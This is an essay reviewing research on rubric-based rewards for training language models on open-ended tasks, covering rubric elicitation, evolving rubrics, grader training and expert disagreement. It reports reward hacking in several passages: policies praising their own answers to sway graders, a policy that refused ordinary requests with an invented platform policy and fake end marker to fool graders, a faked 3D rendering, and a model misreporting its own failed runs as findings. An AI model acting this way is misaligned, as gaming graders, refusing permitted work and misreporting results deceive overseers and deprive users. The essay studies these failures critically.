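Splitting a criterion reveals finer differences within a requirement that somebody already thought of. It can't reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of policies that learn to praise their own answers, with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which can persuade a grader that the advice really is relevant. (Rezaei later led the work on self-distillation.)

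Their method looks for such faults by comparing responses during training. For each prompt, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes eight responses, and a control model writes another eight. The control is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. A more capable model, o3-mini, reads the responses in pairs alongside the existing rubric and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns them into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, leaving about eight. GPT-4.1-mini grades the responses on the original, human-written criteria and the new ones, and GRPO updates the policy.

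Rezaei and colleagues give a formal reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. Then the update that the rubric produces, $g_{\text{rubric}}$, differs from the ideal update, $g_{\text{true}}$, by at most

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le C \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{missing}} |w_k|$$

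where $C$ depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its weights. Every missing criterion that somebody adds reduces the sum. But this assumes that the new criterion really belongs on the list, has the right weight and is graded correctly.

| Training | Score on general rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
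| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| Plus comparison with the untrained model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| Plus comparison with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

Criteria from comparisons mostly worked better than criteria from single responses. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 after the adjustment for length, so much of it probably came from longer answers. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of its 198 questions. Some of the new criteria were meant to prevent gaming, such as a rule against listing too many details, but Rezaei and colleagues did not measure how often the policy exploited its grader with and without them.

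Some separate evidence suggests that comparison reveals differences that scores miss. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried to predict how well models would do on hard questions from their correct answers to easy ones. Comparing the models' working in pairs cut the prediction error by a factor of 5.3 relative to a baseline that used only scores. Rating each piece of working on its own did not reliably beat the baseline. But models from late 2024 could not reliably judge the first reasoning models of early 2025 this way, so comparison may also fail when the model being trained is of a new kind.

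### Rubrics that evolve with the policy

Shao and colleagues revise the rubric at every training step. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes permanent criteria for each question from documents found by web search. During training, it reads all the policy's responses to the question and the results of the policy's own searches. It then adds criteria that reward useful new information or penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate.

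GPT-4.1-mini then grades the responses. A program deletes any added criterion on which every response gets the same score, and keeps only those whose scores vary most. This keeps the list short, but it favors criteria that separate the responses, and the shuffled criteria in *RuACT* show that such criteria don't necessarily measure quality. The program also deletes an added penalty as soon as every response avoids the fault, so the fault could return and go unpenalized until GPT-4.1 notices it again.

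The evolving criteria raised the average score by up to 2 points over the permanent criteria alone, and the gap grew during training. In a further test, Qwen3-8B replaced both GPT models, writing the evolving criteria and grading the responses. It was far weaker than the policy, which had also started as Qwen3-8B but had since been trained to imitate 16,000 research sessions by GPT-5. The policy averaged 54.5 on the four tests, while the original Qwen3-8B averaged 31.9 with the same search tools.

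After 1,000 steps, the policy reached 58.3 with Qwen3-8B and 59.6 with the GPT models. This is unusually direct evidence that a stronger model can still improve when a weak model updates its rubric. But 13 of the 15.4 points gained across the four tests came from the scientific literature test, and scores on the other three rose by only 0.1 to 1.6 points. Separate rewards for format, searching and citations also contributed. The description of the experiment covers only the evolving criteria, so GPT-4.1 may still have written the permanent ones.

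### Training the writer and the grader in turns

A developer can also train a model to write rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, Rubric-ARM. The researchers start with two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write rubrics and one to grade, and data in which each prompt has two responses and a label for the better one.

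Both copies first learn by imitating example rubrics and verdicts. Training then alternates between two phases. In the first, the writer stays fixed while the grader learns to pick the labelled response with the help of the writer's rubric. In the second, the grader stays fixed and the writer earns a reward whenever its rubric leads the grader to the right choice. Training the grader first gave an average accuracy of 74.8% on ten tests, against 72.4% for training the writer first. An untrained Qwen3-8B in both roles scored 58.9%.

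GRPO with Rubric-ARM as the grader raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on tests of instruction following and helpfulness from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when a rival trained grader was used. The grader, Qwen3-8B, was about the same size as the policy but is a newer model.

Rubric-ARM's training ends before the policy's begins, and its rubrics depend only on the prompt. It can write a rubric for any new question, but its rubrics won't change when the policy develops a new habit or a criterion becomes saturated. *EvoLM* (2026) instead alternates between training the policy and training the rubric writer. The writer learns from pairs of the policy's own responses, while the grader stays fixed. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates both the policy and the writer within each step, on the grounds that less frequent updates lag behind changes in the policy.

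### Writing at the speed of training

The methods differ in who writes the updates and in how much changes once the policy starts training:

| Method | Policy | Who updates the rubric | Grader | What changes during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POW3R | 4 to 8 billion parameters | A formula; people wrote the criteria | GPT-5.4-nano | Weights |
| *RuACT* | Qwen3, 1.7 and 4 billion | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3-32B | Narrower criteria |
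| Rezaei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | o3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | New criteria |
| *DR Tulu* | 8 billion | GPT-4.1, or Qwen3-8B in one test | GPT-4.1-mini, or Qwen3-8B | New criteria |
| Rubric-ARM | Qwen2.5-7B | Trained Qwen3-8B | Trained Qwen3-8B | Nothing |

In most of these experiments, the model that wrote the updates was clearly more capable than the policy, with the exception of the Qwen3-8B test in *DR Tulu*. POW3R requires the least capable updater because its formula uses only the grader's verdicts, but it can't add anything that the original authors left out.

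Writing new criteria during training brings back the difficulty that privileged information was meant to remove. The writer has to decide which differences between two responses are improvements, which amounts to grading without a reference answer, and has less time to do it than an author has before training. The method of Rezaei and colleagues makes about 81,000 comparisons over three passes through 3,364 prompts, far more than anyone could check.

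Rezaei and colleagues reduce the difficulty by telling o3-mini to base every criterion on one of the responses rather than its own knowledge. This works for visible faults such as padding and self-praise, but a false claim can look like a strength. In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. They call adding "This reaction is specific to CO2" a good quality that the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded the sentence would train the policy to make a false claim.

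Shao and colleagues argue that their writer does have privileged information, because it sees search results and several responses at once. The search results can supply facts it doesn't know. The responses come from the policy, so they can show how its attempts differ but not a mistake they all share. Comparing the policy with an older version has a similar limit, since it reveals only what training has changed.

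A developer can also limit how often the writer adds to the rubric. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) instructs a model to add a criterion only if it can point to a definite fault in a response and the existing rubric fails to separate the two responses being compared. If in doubt, the model should add nothing. This makes the writer's job easier, but the rubric misses subtler faults.

When the criteria change, a reward of 0.6 at step 100 doesn't mean the same thing as 0.6 at step 1,000, so the reward can't show whether the policy is improving. Rezaei and colleagues therefore measured progress on separate prompts with fixed, human-written rubrics. Fixed rubrics can also become saturated, so developers have to replace them from time to time, and scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

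## Tasks for which no adequate answer, test or rubric can be written

Revising a rubric during training requires someone who can say what the next criterion should be. People can often recognise a good short story, legal opinion or research plan without being able to list in advance what makes it good. These tasks are hard to specify for different reasons, but a rubric writer can still write down some of the criteria for each.

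### Good answers that share few features

Suppose the prompt is "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter." A good response could be a comic story of 300 words or a slow account of grief in which the keeper never opens the letter. A rubric can require a keeper, a letter and a consistent plot, but a dull story can meet all three requirements. A criterion for what makes the comic story good, such as a surprise in the last line, would count against the sad one.

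A single good response can guide graders where a list of features fails. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, asked graders which of two responses was better and showed them a third, good response for comparison. Neither candidate had to match this reference. The graders were 11 open models, all less capable than GPT-4o, which wrote the references. The table shows how often the graders agreed with people's preferences, averaged over five test sets. Guessing would give 50%.

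| What the grader had | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the two responses | 72.3% |
| The same, with better instructions | 73.7% |
| Its own response as the reference | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's response as the reference | 74.0% |
| The same, and told to pick the response more similar to it | 77.7% |
| The same, with detailed instructions on how to use it | 79.1% |

The reference helped little until the instructions explained how to use it. In conversations with several turns it added almost nothing, as the best method scored 76.5% without a reference and 76.7% with one. The detailed instructions also told graders to discourage content beyond the reference. That suits a factual request, but a grader given the comic lighthouse story as its reference might mark down the sad one for being different. The test sets cover mainly instruction following, conversation and summaries,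 so they are weak evidence about grading stories.

Shi and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model first learned to imitate responses from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. It then compared its own responses with one another, using DeepSeek-V3's as references, and the researchers trained it on these verdicts with direct preference optimisation. The grader was therefore as capable as the policy. Compared with imitation alone, this raised average scores by 20.2 points on AlpacaEval and 17.1 on Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model compares responses. Self-grading without references produced most of that gain, and adding the references raised scores by a further 5.3 and 3.6 points.

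### Rewriting a vague question

Another approach is to change the question until somebody can write a rubric for it. *QUBRIC* gives the example of a user who asked "how much testosterone level are safe in mens". A model made this more specific by asking for the upper limit in a 2018 medical guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six rubric criteria, so the policy had nothing to learn from them. A better version puts the policy in the role of a sports doctor reviewing the health check of an Olympic powerlifter with a testosterone level of 1,450 ng/dL. Ten of the 13 criteria in its rubric separated the four responses, including one that required ruling out natural causes.

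To produce such questions, the method has four strong models answer the original question. It then extracts the main points of their answers and builds a scenario whose only valid core answer is one or two of those points. A model compares a strong response with the policy's own and turns what the policy left out into criteria. The method keeps a question only if the policy, before this training, meets between 20% and 50% of the criteria.

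The policy was Qwen2.5-32B, and the grader was the more capable Qwen3-235B. The table shows scores on two parts of Arena-Hard.

| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Questions reworded but no narrower | 67.1 | 51.6 |
| Scenarios without the main points | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| The full method | 76.5 | 58.9 |

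Training with rubrics on the original, vague questions left the policy slightly worse than before, so narrowing the questions mattered more than the rubrics alone. The gain in creative writing is surprising because every training question had a definite core answer and a story has none. This gain suggests that what a policy learns from gradable questions can carry over to others. The policy's score on MuSR, a set of narrative reasoning problems with exact answers, rose from 64.5 to 68.8, which is firmer evidence of carryover. The transfer results come from single runs.

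The experiments also show why vague questions are a problem for graders. Graders disagreed on 12.1% of verdicts for the quarter of questions where the policy's responses varied least, and on 17.6% for the quarter where they varied most.

Rewriting prompts also removes some useful training. People ask vague questions, and a good reply may ask the user what they need to know or cover the most likely cases. A policy trained only on questions like the sports doctor's gets no reward for doing either. If a story prompt is narrowed until it has one core answer, the policy no longer practises writing stories.

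### Experts who disagree

For HealthBench, several physicians often judged whether the same response met the same criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time, compared with the 77.5% observed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at only about 0.36.

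GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, does about as well as a physician by this loose standard. Its agreement with physicians was 0.71 on a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic.

Differences in strictness between physicians explain very little of the disagreement. The physician giving the verdict accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion being judged accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on physicians' inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate these two because no physician judged the same case twice. Inconsistency could be large. In a study they cite, pathologists who reexamined the same borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

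Disagreement caused by missing context or ambiguous phrasing is easier to remove. On prompts that physicians had tagged with these problems, the graders split in 28.0% of cases. They split in 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% on prompts with no uncertainty. Question writers can therefore reduce disagreement by including the missing facts, much as *QUBRIC* does. But the tags explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement would remain.

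Lawyers disagree too. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade open legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 means that different markers would give identical results. The average of all 17 reached 0.96. If the professors' differences are random, the reliability of an average of $k$ markers follows from that of one marker, $r$:

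$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.58$, this gives 0.87 for five markers and 0.96 for 17, which matches the study. A developer can therefore get a more consistent standard by paying several experts.

Averaging is less suitable when experts disagree for good reasons. If three of five lawyers think a contract is void and two have a sound argument that it is valid, an average treats the second answer as 40% right, although none of the five believes that. German examination law forbids marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Model graders don't seem to accept such answers by themselves. In a Thai study that Nagl describes, three examiners disagreed about how to read an unclear grading rule. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible.

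A rubric writer can still set criteria for the argument instead of the conclusion. A legal answer can earn points for stating the legal requirement, applying it to the facts and answering the main objection, whichever side it favors. Such a scheme also helps human markers agree. In one German mock exam, the spread between markers fell from 5.25 to 2.94 points on an 18-point scale when they had a marking scheme.

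Crediting arguments gets harder when the conclusion changes the rest of the task. Suppose question A is worth 4 points, and question B, worth 6, comes up only if the answer to A is "yes". If a candidate gives a defensible "no", marking the answer out of 10 penalizes a legitimate choice, while marking it out of 4 gives full marks for much less work. Nagl recommends writing a separate path for each defensible choice and referring any unforeseen path to the examiner. In a training run that produces millions of responses, people can't review many of them.

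### Quality that shows only in the whole

A retirement speech can end with a joke or a moment of silence, but probably not both. A weighted sum that scores each ending separately can't express this. If the moment of silence adds 3 points to a speech without a joke, it also adds 3 points to a speech with one. The rubric writer can add a criterion against combining the two, but a rubric with 20 elements has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three that might need their own criteria.

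When no adequate rubric can be written, experts can still judge whole responses by comparing them. In a test that Nagl describes, practising lawyers graded answers that researchers had produced at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. The lawyers' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, and 0.15 when they used rubrics.

This exaggerates the advantage of comparison. The researchers created the quality levels by prompting, so every aspect of an answer got better or worse together, and nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers. On real American law exams, GPT-5 with the professor's rubric did no better comparing answers in pairs than marking them one by one.

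Pairwise comparison also leaves the judgement to the grader. In the test with three quality levels, GPT-5.4 reached a correlation of only 0.38 when it used pairwise comparison and 0.20 when it used the rubric. The method that works best for lawyers works poorly for a strong model, and a weaker one would probably do no better.

A single error can also spoil an otherwise complete answer. In a Polish study, a model grader that had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three judgments written by models. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Rubric writers can name such errors in advance and make them decisive, like the essential criteria described earlier, but examiners disagree about which errors should fail an answer. Nagl notes that nobody has tested whether such a rule would have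 caught the Polish errors.

### Results that take years

It may take a decade to find out whether a research plan was good. Unlike a forecasting question, a plan has a result only if somebody carries it out, so the plans a grader rejects can never be scored on their results. The result also depends on luck and on who did the work, and nobody can rerun the decade to separate these from the quality of the plan.

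A rubric's author can write down what a research plan needs now. For example, the plan should say which result would count against its hypothesis, and its budget should cover the experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how useful such criteria are. It tested models on the regular work of the research organisation Epoch AI and found that they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Staff can judge an experimental plan within days, so current models would still learn something from criteria for that part of the work. It will take years to learn whether the directions were as promising as they looked.

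### Faults too various to list

In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A rubric author who had foreseen this mistake could have added the criterion "no run fails because of the token limit", but that criterion would not catch a different mistake in the next experiment.

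An author can instead write a general criterion, such as "rules out faults in the set-up before interpreting failures". Such a criterion covers many faults nobody has thought of, but the grader has to understand the experiment well enough to find them. A program that counts empty answers would have been enough to check the narrow criterion.

Some faults are also invisible in the finished product. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a design project in which GPT-5.5 faked a rendering. Noticing the fake required opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry, which is likely to be as hard for an AI judge as it was for GPT-5.5.

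### A policy that also fooled the stronger grader

During training, a policy can develop a fault that no rubric author would have thought to list. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this with general user requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. (This Liu also worked on the study of references, but is not the Liu behind CompassVerifier.) The team treated the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 graders to reproduce its marks from 0 to 9. They then used these graders to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

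The table shows how closely four of the graders agreed with gpt-oss-120b (100 is perfect agreement) and how gpt-oss-120b marked the policies they had trained.

| Grader | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's marks for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons, trained only on the marks | 86.0 | Fell late in training |
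| Qwen3-8B, reasons, also imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The second grader and the fourth agreed with gpt-oss-120b to almost the same degree, but only the fourth seemed to produce a better policy. Larger graders without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

The marks rose because the policy had learned to trick the grader. Trained from Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, it learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed, it replied that a platform policy forbade writing essays. It then wrote a marker that appeared to end its response, added a note praising the refusal, and invented the text of a policy that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 100 responses they read. After they rewrote the grading instructions to warn against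 it, the trick still fooled gpt-oss-120b.

So did GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6 on the creative-writing part, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2, but only 39.1 on the hard prompts. In a later experiment, a policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter grader that compared responses in pairs scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on the hard prompts. *QUBRIC* also uses Arena-Hard to measure its gain in creative writing, and Shi and colleagues use it for some of the gains they report. Nothing suggests that those policies cheated, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

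The 4-billion-parameter grader was half the size of the Llama policy, but it was newer and reasoned before it graded, so it is unclear which model was more capable. The experiment still gives reason for caution about weak graders, because the policy found a weakness that its grader shared with two much stronger models.

It is weaker evidence about rubrics, because Liu and colleagues gave them only to graders without reasoning, which read the whole list and then gave one mark. A separate yes-or-no check, such as "names at least one habit to change", might have caught the refusal, and a weak grader could probably apply it. The criteria that can be written for a task can rule out such gross failures even when they can't separate a good essay from a fair one.

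### Hand grading against benchmark scores

Two models with similar benchmark scores can get quite different grades when people judge their work, which suggests that benchmarks don't capture most of what people value. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Graded by hand on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

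The tasks all come from one organisation, Epoch, and its preferences may explain part of the gap. The human graders worked from a rubric, so Epoch could write down what it wanted. But it couldn't give the rubric to a weak grader, because applying it took people who know the work. Models would be poor substitutes for these people, because the models preferred their own output to better human work.

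The Remote Labor Index uses a reference as a guide, as Shi and colleagues do, but its judges are people. They compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which the best agent did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. A person has to inspect the work for each verdict, so the method is much too slow to reward a policy in training.

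### How much valuable work criteria can reach

Chen and colleagues' survey calls rubrics "the enduring bridge between human intentions and machine behavior". This optimism can be defended even if nobody can describe good work completely. A rubric only has to tell better responses from worse ones among those the policy currently writes, and on most valuable work the policy still fails many criteria that people can write. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. All 91 tasks have written criteria, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

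Task writers can partly overcome each obstacle by supplying missing context, crediting arguments instead of conclusions, and averaging the views of several experts. This takes a lot of expert time, but not a prohibitive amount. For one set of Chinese legal tasks, experts spent about three hours on each task, including its rubric. Some work that was once ungradable also becomes routine. Epoch removed a chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

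The pessimistic case is that the criteria people write are not a fair sample of what matters. People write criteria that are easy to state and grade, and training improves performance on those. Once the policy meets them, its responses differ only in ways nobody could describe, and those differences earn no reward. Hong and colleagues point out that meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. The easy criteria may make up most of the score. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work the models submitted. On this view, training on a rubric produces work that looks finished but lacks the part a client is paying for.

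The disagreement is largely about whether qualities left out of the rubric improve along with those in it. In *QUBRIC* they apparently did, since the policy also got better at problems unlike those it trained on. In the medical experiment described earlier, however, judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained model. The results may differ because the rewritten questions in *QUBRIC* limited the length of the answer, and 30% of the reward came from general criteria such as safety and factual accuracy. The medical rubrics mostly rewarded adding things.

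If that is the explanation, careful authors can prevent much of the damage, and the optimists are right about work whose form and length somebody can fix in advance. Stories and research plans are harder. A developer who trains on the part of such a task that a rubric can cover needs people to compare samples of the policy's work from before and after training, without the rubric, to find out whether the rest got better or worse.
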